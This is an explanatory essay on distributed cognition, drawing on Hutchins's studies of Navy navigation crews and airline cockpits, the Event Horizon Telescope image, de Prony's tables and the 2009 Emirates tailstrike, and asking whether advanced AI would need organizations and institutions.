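# Distributed cognition in teams, ships and institutions, and whether advanced AI needs them

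## What it means to say that a group solves a problem

Distributed cognition is a research tradition in cognitive science that studies how people, tools and procedures represent and transform information as one system. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins began this work in the 1980s by watching navigators on the bridge of a US Navy ship, and researchers have since studied airline cockpits, laboratories and offices in the same way. Their main proposal is that a crew with its charts and instruments remembers and calculates in ways that nobody could work out by examining the crew members one at a time. People have done most of their science and engineering through groups of this sort, and it is not obvious whether a very capable AI system would need them too.

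The 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 is a good first example. The ring of light around the black hole is about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly a hundred-millionth of a degree. A telescope can resolve angles down to about $\lambda/L$, the wavelength divided by the telescope's width. At the 1.3-millimeter wavelength the astronomers used, the 30-meter dish in Spain alone could not separate points closer than about nine arcseconds, which is more than 200,000 times too coarse. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. I* (2019), the collaboration's overview paper, explains that if stations far apart record the same source at the same moment, $L$ becomes the distance between them. The array had eight stations at six places, up to 10,700 kilometers apart as seen from M87, so $\lambda/L$ was about 25 microarcseconds.

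Each station recorded its signal against an atomic clock. Two centers, one in Massachusetts and one in Germany, each took one frequency band, lined up the recordings in time and correlated them for every pair of telescopes. This produced numbers called visibilities, each measuring one component of the pattern of brightness on the sky. The visibilities were sparse, so many different images would have fitted them, and the choice of method mattered a good deal. Four teams therefore made images separately. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) reports that the collaboration barred them from discussing even which stations might have poor data, to reduce the risk of group bias. All four teams found a ring that was brighter on its southern side.

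*Coloring Black Holes* (2026), a study of the choices behind the picture, describes the second stage as less ad hoc and more mechanical. Three software pipelines each ran through a thousand or more combinations of settings. The astronomers kept the combinations that fitted the data and also recovered known shapes, such as a disk and a crescent, from artificial data. They then took the best combination from each pipeline and averaged the three images to make the picture the newspapers printed.

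No single participant could have produced the image. One step required observing from Chile, Spain and Hawaii at once, which no single telescope can do. The case also illustrates the basic terms. A *representation* is a state that stands for something else, as a visibility stands for part of the pattern of light. An *artifact* is a made thing that stores or transforms information, such as the clocks, the recordings and the imaging programs. A *cognitive system* is any unit whose behavior we explain by the representations it holds and transforms. It can be as small as one astronomer or as large as the whole collaboration with its telescopes. Choosing the *unit of analysis* means deciding what to include in that system.

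The right unit of analysis depends on the question. Studying one astronomer is enough to explain why that astronomer preferred smoother images, but explaining why the published picture shows a ring, and why anyone should trust it, requires studying the stations, the correlators, the four teams and the rule that the teams not communicate with each other. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) argue in *Distributed Cognition* that a cognitive process includes whatever works together in it, wherever the parts are. They allow that the individual is sometimes the right unit.

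### Computation as movement from one medium to another

A researcher can treat a brain, a logbook and a correlator as parts of one process by defining computation broadly. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes computation as "the propagation of representational state across a variety of media." A medium here is anything that can hold a representation, such as memory, speech, paper or a disk.

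Long multiplication on paper is about the smallest example. Somebody working out 47 × 68 reads an 8 and a 7 off the page, recalls that they make 56, writes down the 6 and remembers the 5 for the next step. After a few more rounds the page shows 376 and 2,820, and adding them gives 3,196. The state of the problem moves back and forth between paper and memory throughout. The person only ever multiplies single digits, but the person and the paper together multiply two-digit numbers, and could manage ten-digit ones with a bigger sheet. This is the sort of case Hutchins has in mind when he says that a person working with a tool has very different cognitive properties from the same person alone.

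The black hole image fits the same description. A radio wave becomes a voltage, then digits on a disk, then a visibility, then a patch of brightness on a screen, and finally something an astronomer sees and describes to a colleague. At each step, whether it happens in a head or in a machine, one can ask what the state stands for, what form it takes and what was lost on the way. Hutchins doesn't commit to a view of what kind of computation goes on inside people. His account requires only that whatever happens there is part of a larger process.

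Hollan and colleagues say that a cognitive process can be spread across the members of a group, between minds and the material things around them, and over time, with earlier work changing what later work involves. They also argue that social organization is a kind of cognitive architecture. Cognitive processes involve information moving along paths and changing as it goes, and stable paths reflect some underlying architecture. A group's organization largely determines who passes what to whom, so it does for the group some of what wiring does for a brain.

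Suppose the same astronomers, with the same data and programs, had talked freely from the first day instead of working under the rule of silence. They might well have produced the same ring, but four matching images would have been much weaker evidence for it, since one team's early guess could have steered the other three. Hutchins claims that groups must have cognitive properties "not predictable from a knowledge of the properties of the individuals in the group." This rules out predicting the result from the individuals alone, but someone who also knew the rules connecting them might predict it quite well.

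Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, says that distributed cognition is a perspective on cognition, that it makes no empirical claims of its own, and that no set of experiments could prove or disprove it. Any process, even one within a single brain, can look distributed at some scale. The perspective alone therefore cannot show that AI will need institutions. It can suggest where to look for evidence, which has to come from particular systems.

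### Three ideas that are easy to confuse with it

The *extended mind* is a philosophical thesis about where an individual's mind stops. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and walks there too. We would ordinarily say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he also believed it before opening the notebook, and part of that belief lay outside his skull.

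Clark and Chalmers argue that a notebook can be part of a person's thinking if he has reliable access to it. To the objection that a notebook is too easy to lose, and that real thinking belongs to whatever a person always carries around, they answer that brains also fail at times. Otto's notebook meets their conditions because he consults it constantly, can easily get at its contents, trusts what he finds, and endorsed each entry when he wrote it. They think the internet would usually fail this test, though a spouse or a regular waiter might pass it in some domain.

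Hutchins names two differences between the extended mind and distributed cognition. The extended mind applies only to cases in which thinking crosses the boundary of the organism, and it assumes a center, such as Otto, from which the mind extends. The telescope collaboration has no such center. One can reject the claim about Otto's beliefs and still accept that a process running through many people and machines produced the image.

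*Group agency* concerns whether a group has aims. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, which builds on a 2011 book with the philosopher Philip Pettit, List (2021) counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, has preferences about how they should be, and can act on those preferences in light of its representations. A firm is the standard example. Economists explain its behavior by attributing goals to it, and List argues that if our best explanations cannot do without those goals, we have provisional grounds for thinking them real. The pedestrians on a street do not qualify, since treating them as an agent makes nothing easier to explain. List also excludes workers on strike because, although they act together, the agents are still the individual workers.

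A group can process information without being an agent in this sense. Hutchins uses a queue at a ticket counter as an example of a public memory. People's positions in line record the order in which they arrived, so nobody has to remember it, and each person's place in the record disappears when they leave. But the queue has no goals, and we can explain how it works without mentioning any.

The *wisdom of crowds* means combining separate answers to the same question. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported on a competition at an English livestock show to guess the weight of an ox after slaughter and dressing. The median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of less than one percent. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the data, corrected some errors and found that the mean matched the true weight exactly.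 *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) uses the contest to illustrate the general method of deriving one collective judgment from many individual ones, because the result may be closer to the truth than a single person's judgment.

Each of Galton's competitors answered the whole question without using anyone else's card, and a lucky or expert butcher could have got the weight right alone. By contrast, a correlator in Germany cannot start until stations elsewhere have recorded data. Real systems often combine both arrangements. Making the black hole image took a long chain of steps from antenna to picture, including a comparison of independent answers near the end.

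### What advanced AI might need from institutions

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes from training on large amounts of data. An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools to do things like search files or run code. Ordinary software, often called a harness, stores the model's notes, gives it access to tools and controls what it may do. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of this software, describes the model and harness together in Hutchins's terms, since what an agent can know and remember depends partly on its surroundings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own hands. Language models failed to coordinate in the game until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking, after which they played reasonably well. Whether "the AI"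 can play Hanabi therefore depends on whether one means the model alone or the model with those steps.

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to design better successors, which then repeat the process faster. The simplest version of the idea assumes that research ability is inside the model. If much of that ability lies in how laboratories organize their work, better models might also need an organization, or might have to build one. Some writers, among them James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, hold that intelligence has always been social. But the claim that AI will need institutions can mean several things, and an argument for one of them often doesn't support the others.

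It may mean that advanced AI has a *need for organization*: it must have roles, shared records and procedures, whoever fills the roles. In the 1790s the French government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for enormous new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions. With the existing methods, as de Prony recalled in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, nobody could hope to live long enough to finish. So he set up a sort of factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight skilled calculators worked out the top row of each sheet, and a larger group filled in the other ninety-nine rows using only addition and subtraction. Square numbers show why that can be enough: the gaps between 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, which grow by 2 each time, so anyone who has the first few numbers can continue the list by addition. De Prony claimed that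 the workers of "the most limited intelligence" made the fewest errors, though the account gives no error counts.

Producing the tables required the arrangement, but the bottom group did not have to be people. The English mathematician Charles Babbage later designed a machine to do that kind of addition, citing the French tables as an example of the labor it would save. The need for organization may also shrink as the workers improve. De Prony's workshop produced about 2.3 million numbers, 99 percent of them by the mechanical procedure, and did everything twice. If each number took one addition, that is some 4.5 million additions, or more than twelve years of work for one clerk doing a thousand a day without a day off. A fast enough machine makes most of that division of labor unnecessary. Speed would not have helped the black hole astronomers in the same way, because they relied on their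 organization partly for distance between telescopes and independence between teams.

A different claim, the *need for human members*, is that people must fill some of the roles. Galton's contest can illustrate it, though it involved hardly any organization beyond the cards and a rule for picking the middle one. A good scale would have weighed the ox better than any crowd, but Galton also wanted the *vox populi*, the voice of the people, on the democratic principle of "one vote one value." A machine's estimate, however accurate, can't show what these people think.

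Then there is *standing*, the recognition by others that lets an actor sign, own, publish, be believed or be admitted. The accuracy of de Prony's tables was fixed once the last sheet came in, but other scholars still had to decide whether to trust them. De Prony relied on the astronomer Jean-Baptiste Delambre, who had tested the tables over several months and vouched for them in a report that corrected no logarithms. De Prony told the French Academy of Sciences in 1824 that a judgment from such a man "must surely inspire confidence." A lone genius or a single machine with a perfect set of tables would have needed somebody like Delambre just as much.

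Companies can have standing too. They can own property and sign contracts in their own name, and their legal status is separate from that of the people in them. List tentatively argues that AI systems could, under certain conditions, hold limited rights and legal personhood in a similar way. An AI system with that status might not need a human to sign for it, but it would still depend on legislatures and courts to grant the status and on other parties to honor it.

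## How a navigation crew finds a ship's position

On the Navy ships Hutchins studied, one sailor can navigate alone far out at sea. Near a harbor, the ship has little room to maneuver and the calculations can come faster than one person can do them, so a team takes over. In Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of *Cognition in the Wild*, Charles Bazerman describes the team on the ship Hutchins calls the Palau, a helicopter transport that sailed through San Diego harbor. The team had up to ten members and usually worked out the ship's position every three minutes.

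Hutchins came to the subject by chance in November 1980, while aboard a ship to study its steam plant crew. After most of a week below the waterline, he spent his last few hours on the bridge, partly to get some fresh air. He went back to sea in 1984 as a civilian psychologist working for the Navy. He meant to study how individual navigators think, and realized only after his first period aboard how much of the thinking they did as a team. His method, *cognitive ethnography*, combines long observation of people at their ordinary work with close analysis of recordings. He transcribed the sailors' talk from audiotape, and years later used the video to study what they did with their hands. He could follow the work because he had navigated racing yachts.

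### The fix cycle

A crew can find its ship's position from the directions to two landmarks. A *bearing* is a direction measured clockwise from north, so 090 degrees is east and 180 is south. Suppose a water tower on shore bears 176 degrees from the ship, almost due south. If a navigator draws a line on the chart that reaches the tower in that direction, the ship must be somewhere on the line. A bearing to a second landmark gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross. Navigators call each line a *line of position* and the resulting position a *fix*.

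The navigators begin at the chart table by choosing three landmarks for the next fix. They have to anticipate where the ship will be by then, and they want bearing lines that cross at steep angles, because shallow crossings magnify errors. If a landmark is two nautical miles away, a one-degree error in its bearing shifts its line by about 70 yards at the ship. This moves the fix by the same 70 yards if another line crosses it at a right angle, but by about 270 yards if the lines cross at 15 degrees.

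Navigators try out these lines before drawing any of them, as Hutchins describes in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*. Sometimes they only look at the chart and name landmarks. They may also sketch the lines in the air half a meter above the chart, trace them on the paper with a finger, or lay the edge of a plotting tool where a line might go. The formal plotting task includes only the final pencil line, so a study limited to that task would miss most of how they choose the lines.

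A sailor stands outside on each side of the ship with an *alidade*, a telescopic sight that shows the landmark and a compass scale together. A gyrocompass, which finds true north with a spinning wheel instead of a magnet, keeps the scale aligned. When the signal comes over the intercom, one of the sailors aims at the tower and reads the scale. The signal matters because the ship keeps moving, so the crew has to take all three bearings close together. At 10 knots (nautical miles per hour), the ship covers about 56 yards in ten seconds, enough to change the bearing of a tower 1,000 yards off its side by about three degrees.

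The sailor reports "one seven six" over the intercom to the recorder on the bridge. The recorder writes the number in a log and repeats it aloud for the plotter, who sets it on a *hoey*, a protractor with a movable arm. The plotter lays the hoey on the chart so that the arm passes through the tower and the base lines up with the chart's north, then pencils a line near where the ship ought to be. The tower's bearing has now gone from a view through a telescope to three digits, a spoken phrase, a log entry, an angle on a protractor and a line on a chart.

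Two more bearings give two more lines, and the three lines usually form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point. Two lines would be enough to give a position, but they nearly always cross somewhere, even when the bearings are bad, so the crew uses the third to check whether the bearings agree. Hutchins remarks that a navigator's anxiety is generally proportional to the size of the triangle.

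Meanwhile, another sailor measures the water's depth with a fathometer and records it. The team occasionally compares the visual fix with radar and other sources. The navigator and an assistant supervise, interpret the chart and logs, and give orders to the helmsman.

The team then projects where the ship will be at the next fix. *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight* (Hutchins, 2010) explains why the three-minute interval makes the arithmetic easy. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship's speed in knots equals the number of hundreds of yards it travels in three minutes. If the last two fixes are 1,500 yards apart, the ship is making 15 knots. If it holds its course and speed, the next fix should be another 1,500 yards along, and the navigators can look for landmarks suited to that position. Because a nautical mile is closer to 2,025 yards,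 the rule overstates the speed by around one percent, which hardly matters over three minutes.

Bazerman points out that nobody on the team knows everything going on at any one moment. The sailor at the alidade has to find a tower, read a number and report it without talking over anyone else. Even the navigator, who understands the whole process, works mostly from what other people have written down.

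A thread on the mariners' forum gCaptain, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, offers some outside confirmation that the Navy worked this way. One poster writes that a 1990 paper by Hutchins matches what he saw on Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987. He adds that the paper leaves out another team, elsewhere in the ship, which plotted the position by radar at the same time as a comparison and an immediate backup. A reply notes that the book does discuss the room where that team worked. The bridge crew was therefore part of a larger system that had a second way of finding the ship's position.

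### How the crew catches its mistakes

Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, report on navigation teams aboard several ships, three of which they recorded on tape. The sailors made surprisingly many mistakes, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them, so no one would have suspected so many from the finished plots alone. Seifert and Hutchins give no counts, so we can't tell from their paper how these crews would compare with a different kind of team or with a machine.

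Plotting the bearings exposes some mistakes. If a sailor misreads a bearing of 176° as 167°, the line for a tower two nautical miles away misses the ship by more than 600 yards, and the triangle grows. Other mistakes go undetected unless a colleague notices them. To do so, according to Seifert and Hutchins, the colleague must have access to the mistake or some sign of it, know enough to recognize it, be paying attention, and have a useful perspective on it.

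Perspective matters because people can handle the same number differently. To the sailor at the alidade, 176 may be just three digits on a scale. The plotter has to turn it back into a direction, and can see at once if that direction is absurd.

The plotter is also likely to know how the mistake came about. Sailors start on the team with the simplest jobs, which involve gathering data, and later move on to processing it, so someone who receives a strange bearing has usually spent time taking bearings. Seifert and Hutchins think this arrangement helps a good deal, though apparently nobody intended it.

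The ship's layout also helps, because the plotting and steering areas and the two lookout positions are close together. According to the University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, this lets senior navigators watch the juniors, help them and take over if necessary. Hutchins calls what a person can see or hear of the work their *horizon of observation*. In his 1990 paper, summarized in AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, he argues that wide horizons and overlapping knowledge keep the team working when one part of it fails. Sailors helped each other so often that the real division of labor was very different from the official one.

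These practices have drawbacks. People who can hear everything are easier to distract, and training several people in the same skill takes time. The stress of a heavy workload may cause sailors to make more mistakes and leave them less attention for noticing other people's. Some ships give the job of checking to an *evaluator*, a qualified navigator who watches the work without doing any of the calculations. The ship then has one fewer person to calculate, and the evaluator may find a mistake much later than someone involved in the calculation would have. Seifert and Hutchins say they know of no way to quantify these tradeoffs.

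They also consider showing the full compass circle to the sailors taking bearings, who could see only part of the scale. The full circle would remind them that each number is a direction, so they might catch more of their own misreadings. But a sailor who knows roughly what the bearing should be may also start to see it on the scale. The astronomers who photographed the black hole had a similar worry when they stopped their four imaging teams from talking to each other. Hutchins later explored the general problem with a computer simulation, in which more communication was not always better.

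#### Learning on the job

Seifert and Hutchins think mistakes are inevitable, partly because people get tired and distracted, and partly because experienced sailors leave and inexperienced ones replace them. The newcomers can learn much of what they need to know about working together only by doing it, so the team has to train its own replacements while bringing the ship in.

In one example, a novice on a ship directly west of the harbor entrance had to work out, at noon, how much farther west it could go and still get back to harbor by four. He measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the entrance. An experienced quartermaster, a sailor who specializes in navigation, was watching and told him that they were not going to keep heading west until they reached that point.

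The novice had marked the farthest point from which the ship could get home by four if it were already there. Suppose the ship was one hour from home at noon. It had three hours to spare, so it could continue west for an hour and a half and return in two and a half. If it had gone on to his mark, it would have arrived at three and got home at seven. The mistake gave the quartermaster a good idea of what the novice did and didn't understand. The novice could measure distances and convert them into time, but he had solved a more familiar problem than the one he was given.

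Anyone close enough to hear a correction can learn from it, including people who will later have to correct others. But the teaching is often poor, because the person who spots a mistake also has a job to do and may have time only to complain or tell the novice to do better.

Staff turnover is a strong reason for human crews to organize this way, but a weaker one for AI systems, because a developer can copy a trained model instead of training a beginner whenever somebody retires. But the sailors' careers also ensured that whoever checked a number knew how people usually got it wrong. AI agents that checked each other's work would need another source of that knowledge.

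### When the gyrocompass failed

The Palau's gyrocompass broke down while the ship was entering a narrow channel. The sailors at the alidades could still measure *relative bearings*, the angles between the ship's bow and the landmarks, but they could no longer read off directions from true north. To get those, the crew had to add the ship's heading, which they now had to take from the magnetic compass. Magnetic compasses have become a backup on many large ships, according to *Compasses*, a chapter from a US navigation manual.

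A magnetic compass needs two corrections. *Deviation* is the error that the ship's own magnetism causes, and it changes with the ship's heading. *Variation* is the angle between magnetic north and true north in that part of the world. With $C$ for the compass heading, $D$ for deviation, $V$ for variation and $RB$ for the relative bearing, the true bearing is

$$TB = C + D + V + RB$$

Suppose the compass heading is 040 degrees, the deviation 2 degrees east and the variation 14 degrees east. Navigators add easterly corrections and subtract westerly ones. Adding the deviation gives 042, and adding the variation gives a true heading of 056. If the water tower has a relative bearing of 120 degrees, its true bearing is 176, which the sailor could have read directly off the scale before the breakdown.

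Finding a landmark's true bearing takes three additions, so doing the whole sum separately for three landmarks takes nine. But the ship has only one heading. If the crew works out the true heading of 056 once, with two additions, each landmark needs only one more, for a total of five. Relative bearings of 120, 200 and 310 then give true bearings of 176, 256 and 366, and the last becomes 006 because a full circle is 360 degrees. The shortcut works only if the crew takes the bearings at nearly the same moment. If the ship has turned five degrees since somebody last read the compass, all three answers will be five degrees off.

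For some time the crew left deviation out of the sum. Hutchins counts 38 lines of position, about a dozen fixes' worth, before they discovered the omission. According to UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a course guide to the chapter about the breakdown, they tried 13 different orders for adding the terms. A new order could make the sum easier, but without deviation the answer would still be wrong. In the example above, every order would have put the tower at 174 degrees.

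A mistake like this usually shows in the triangle, but it is harder to find than a single misreading because no one bearing looks worse than the rest. Suppose three landmarks stand a nautical mile from the ship in evenly spaced directions, and all three bearings are two degrees too low. Each line swings two degrees around its landmark and misses the ship by about 70 yards. The lines form a triangle about 240 yards on a side, with the ship in the middle. If the ship and the landmarks lie on a single circle, however, the lines still meet at one point in the wrong place, so there is no triangle to show the error.

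The plotter found the missing term while trying to shrink a triangle that was much too large. On the video, he sets the hoey against one of the lines already on the chart and turns it slightly clockwise, then does the same for another landmark. He says the third bearing aloud and begins to move the hoey's arm toward that number on the scale. Hutchins thinks he was imagining the same small clockwise turn for this line and could see from the scale that clockwise meant larger numbers. All three bearings would then have to increase slightly, as they would if he added a small easterly deviation.

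The video can't show the final step, in which the plotter connected that small increase with deviation, and Hutchins calls this analysis speculative. It still improves on his first attempt, in *Cognition in the Wild*, which treated the episode as a series of calculations that gave no sign the crew was getting closer to the answer. Hutchins later complained that the book, and distributed cognition in general, had been "oddly disembodied."

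### A division of labor that nobody planned

The crew gradually returned to plotting accurate positions. They had also settled on a new way of sharing the arithmetic, after a search that *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) calls rather chaotic. Hutchins describes their solution as modular because they found the ship's true heading separately from adding the relative bearings. This saves additions and lets one person keep the heading up to date while another works on the landmarks' bearings.

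Hutchins claims that nobody designed the crew's division of mental work, though it looks like something an efficiency expert might have recommended. He says the organization discovered the solution before any of its members did. Some of the crew's changes were deliberate, he says, but the division came about as each person adapted to whatever was in front of him. The UC San Diego guide similarly says that no representation of the team's overall activity guided the changes.

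The mechanism behind this can be quite ordinary. Suppose a sailor has the compass heading and the two corrections and is waiting for a relative bearing. He may as well add up the numbers he has. When the bearing arrives, he adds it to the total, then reuses the same total for the next bearing. A colleague who sees him fall behind might start doing the last addition for him. The crew now calculates the true heading once per fix and has divided the work at a sensible point, although neither man planned this. If they later notice what they have been doing, they can repeat it on purpose or teach it to somebody else.

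Hutchins has good evidence for what the sailors did, because he had recordings, but less direct evidence for what they understood. A sailor could have seen the advantage of working out the heading once and started doing it without saying so. By contrast, the plotter discovered the missing term, and the crew changed its work as a result. The crew recovered through a mixture of individual insight and unplanned adjustment, but the recordings don't show exactly how much each contributed.

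Even so, one clear case is enough to show that groups can reorganize themselves without anybody first thinking of a better plan, though it is much weaker evidence that unplanned adjustment usually works. Hutchins observed several ships, but his account of the breakdown concerns one crew on one occasion, and it ended well. Another crew might have settled on a bad arrangement or kept leaving out deviation. Bazerman doubts that military discipline alone can explain how well navigation teams work, since similar teams navigate commercial ships and yachts. But the Palau's sailors also had standard training, written procedures and experience of each other's jobs, and a group of strangers might have done much worse.

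It is also unclear how much the solution would matter to a more capable navigator. Saving four additions per fix helps people calculating under time pressure in a narrow channel. A computer could do all nine additions at once, without needing to divide them up, as with de Prony's tables. It would still need accurate bearings and a way to detect a missing term in its formula. The crew took 38 lines of position to notice theirs, even with the triangles as a warning.

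In the same symposium as Bazerman, the sociologist Bruno Latour argued that Hutchins had built a better laboratory on the deck of a ship than psychologists have indoors. He seems right about the detail of the recordings, since few experiments would have captured three seconds of a man's hand moving over a chart. But an experimenter can repeat a trial. With a ship simulator, researchers could disable the gyrocompass for fifty crews, count how many arrive at the five-addition method, and stop them along the way to ask whether anyone can explain it.

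## How instruments, files and procedures remember and calculate

The Palau's crew had to improvise a division of labor because an instrument had failed. Airline pilots seldom need to, since the manufacturer and the airline have already decided who does each part of a routine job, when, and with what equipment. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins follows one such job, remembering how fast to fly while descending to land. He had observed more than a hundred flights from airline cockpits, but he takes the steps from an airline's manual for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, and doesn't describe any particular flight.

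### Landing speeds on an MD-80

An airliner's wings suit fast flight and can't produce enough lift at landing speeds, so pilots extend *slats* from the front of the wing and *flaps* from the back to enlarge it and increase its lift. Each setting has a minimum speed, below which the airplane gets too close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Extending everything early would put heavy loads on the flaps, so pilots have to make each change near the right speed. The minimum speeds rise with the airplane's weight and therefore differ from one landing to the next. Pilots call setting these speeds a "killer" item because forgetting to do it can cause a fatal crash.

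One of the two pilots flies while the other talks to air traffic control, runs the checklists and operates the other systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they aren't yet busy, the second pilot reads the airplane's weight from a display on the center panel. In Hutchins's example it is 121,600 pounds. The pilot then opens a booklet that usually has one card for every 2,000 pounds, turns to the card for 122,000, and puts it where both of them can see it. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with a clean wing (slats and flaps fully in), 177 with only the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed with full flaps is 128 knots.

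The pilots don't have to work out how weight affects lift, because each card in the booklet lists a weight with its matching speeds. A pilot who chooses the right weight also gets the right speeds. Hutchins calls the booklet a long-term memory because its numbers stay valid for the airplane's whole working life. The open page also records the crew's decision, since either pilot can look over and see which weight they chose.

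The pilots next copy four of the speeds onto their airspeed dials by sliding small markers, called *speed bugs*, around the rim. The second pilot sets one dial and reads the numbers aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them and sets the other. The speeds are now on the card, on two dials, and probably in both pilots' memories.

As the airplane slows, the needle on the dial moves toward the marker at 227. When it gets close, the pilot flying calls for the slats, and the other pilot moves a handle to the matching label. Because of the marker, a pilot only has to see whether the needle is near it, rather than remember a speed, read the dial and compare the two. The pilot still has to remember which wing setting goes with which marker, because the dial has no labels to show this.

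On the final approach, the pilots use an orange marker, the "salmon bug," to show their target speed. The second pilot must speak up if the airplane is more than five knots off. The marker's base covers about ten knots of the scale, so instead of subtracting, the pilot can check whether the needle points at any part of the base. Pilots discovered this use themselves. An engineer told Hutchins that the specifications for the Boeing 757 and 767 don't give a width for the base. On the drawings, it fits between two large tick marks, which makes the marker easy to find without hiding much of the scale.

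Hutchins objects to calling the markers memory aids, because a pilot who uses them may remember fewer numbers than one who doesn't. In his view, the cockpit, meaning the pilots together with their equipment, remembers the speeds. He and his colleagues also designed an autopilot control panel, which they completed in 1994. Hutchins explains in *Distributed Cognition in Aviation* that its guiding principle was to make important conceptual distinctions easy to see.

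### How a wrong weight spreads

Having several copies of a number helps the crew catch some mistakes. Hutchins thinks the most common error pilots make in reading the card is swapping digits. If one pilot sets a marker at 182 instead of 128, it won't match the marker on the other dial or the number on the card. During the final checklist, the pilots must compare their markers with each other's and with the card, and say aloud that they have done so.

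Choosing the wrong card is more dangerous. Suppose the second pilot turns to the one for 102,000 pounds. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the speed an airplane needs grows with the square root of its weight. The landing speed on that card would be about

$$128 \times \sqrt{\frac{102{,}000}{122{,}000}} \approx 117 \text{ knots}$$

Both pilots would set 117, both would find that the dials matched the card, and the airplane would come in 11 knots too slow. Picking the card next to the right one would cause an error of only about one knot. Comparing the copies can't reveal the mistake, because they all come from the same wrong card. To find it, somebody has to compare the card with the weight display, a few inches above the card's usual place. An experienced pilot might also feel that 117 is oddly slow. Hutchins says nobody can predict how many of these extra checks a crew will make, since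 it depends on how much time they have and whether things seem to be going well.

Something very similar happened in March 2009, when an Emirates Airbus A340 took off from Melbourne with 257 passengers. The crew used a laptop to calculate takeoff speeds and engine settings. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the flight computer gave the airplane's weight as 361.9 tonnes, and the first officer meant to add a tonne for late changes but typed 262.9 instead of 362.9. He most likely hit the "2" key instead of the "3" beside it, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The laptop then gave speeds suited to an airplane 100 tonnes lighter.

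The first officer copied the wrong weight and the laptop's results onto the flight plan. The captain checked the laptop while other people were busy around him, and missed the error. The pilots were also supposed to compare the laptop's weight aloud with the flight computer's, but they skipped this while the first officer was confirming their departure clearance. The captain typed the speeds into the flight computer, and the pilots checked them against the flight plan. The speeds matched because both sets had come from the laptop. Later the first officer read the weight on the flight plan as 326.9 and immediately corrected himself to 362.9. He assumed that he had copied the number badly and changed it, so the flight plan now had the right weight but still had the wrong speeds.

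One more check could have caught the error. The flight computer and the laptop each calculated a "green dot" speed, which depends mainly on weight, and the crew had to confirm that the two results were within 2 knots of each other. The results were 265 and 225 knots. The captain accepted 265, and the ATSB suggests that he may have overlooked the difference because both numbers end in a 5. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the bureau also found that the paperwork had no set place for the green dot speed. Pilots recorded it in various informal ways, which made the comparison less reliable.

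The airplane's tail struck the runway when the first officer tried to lift off. The captain called for full thrust, and the airplane lifted off three seconds later, beyond the end of the runway, then hit a light and several antennas. The crew returned and landed without further trouble. Investigators had seen this kind of mistake before. In *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors*, the ATSB lists 31 accidents and incidents between 1989 and mid-2009 that involved wrong takeoff figures. In 2004, a Boeing 747 freighter crashed at Halifax, Canada, killing all seven crew members. Since these are only the known cases, we can't tell from them how often crews make such errors and catch them.

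The Emirates crew's laptop calculated correctly from a mistyped weight, so a more powerful laptop would not have helped. Sending the weight directly from the flight computer to the laptop would have prevented the typing error. But then any mistake in the flight computer's weight would have reached the laptop too, and comparing their results would not have revealed it. An AI system that did both jobs would have the same problem unless it had a separate source for the weight.

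In *How a cockpit forgets speeds*, Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015) argue that Hutchins's account is incomplete because it leaves out the bodily side of flying. They recorded pilots in simulators, played the recordings back and asked the pilots to explain what they had been doing. They conclude that much of flying consists of practiced sequences of movement, which they call "kinetic melodies." A pilot who flies several types of airplane may slip into the sequence for a different cockpit and forget a speed. The ATSB found a related problem with numbers in the Emirates case, where the pilots had flown different types of airplane at such varied weights that a wildly wrong takeoff speed didn't look strange to them.

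This criticism seems fair. Hutchins concedes that crews sometimes miss the landing speeds, but he never saw it happen. His observations are therefore good evidence of how the arrangement normally works, but much weaker evidence of how it fails.

### Files, offices and a claim for rent

Hutchins credits James March and Herbert Simon's 1958 book *Organizations* with treating organizations as cognitive systems before he did. He says his own contribution is to examine the physical things that hold and carry the information. Government offices are a natural place to try this, since so much of their work has consisted of filling in, moving and storing paper.

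The German sociologist Max Weber's classic description of such offices is in *Economy and Society*, published after his death, in 1921 and 1922. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe Weber's bureaucracy as an ideal type, or model, of an organization with a hierarchy, fixed rules and professional officials who are appointed on merit and treat cases impersonally. In the passages reprinted in New Learning Online's *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, higher offices supervise lower ones, people can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one by a set route, and officials manage by means of written files. Weber also observed that an office tends to outlast whoever holds it. The next official inherits the duties and the files, so knowledge of a case need not disappear when somebody retires. A ship's log similarly preserves information for a navigation team, though mostly for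 minutes at a time.

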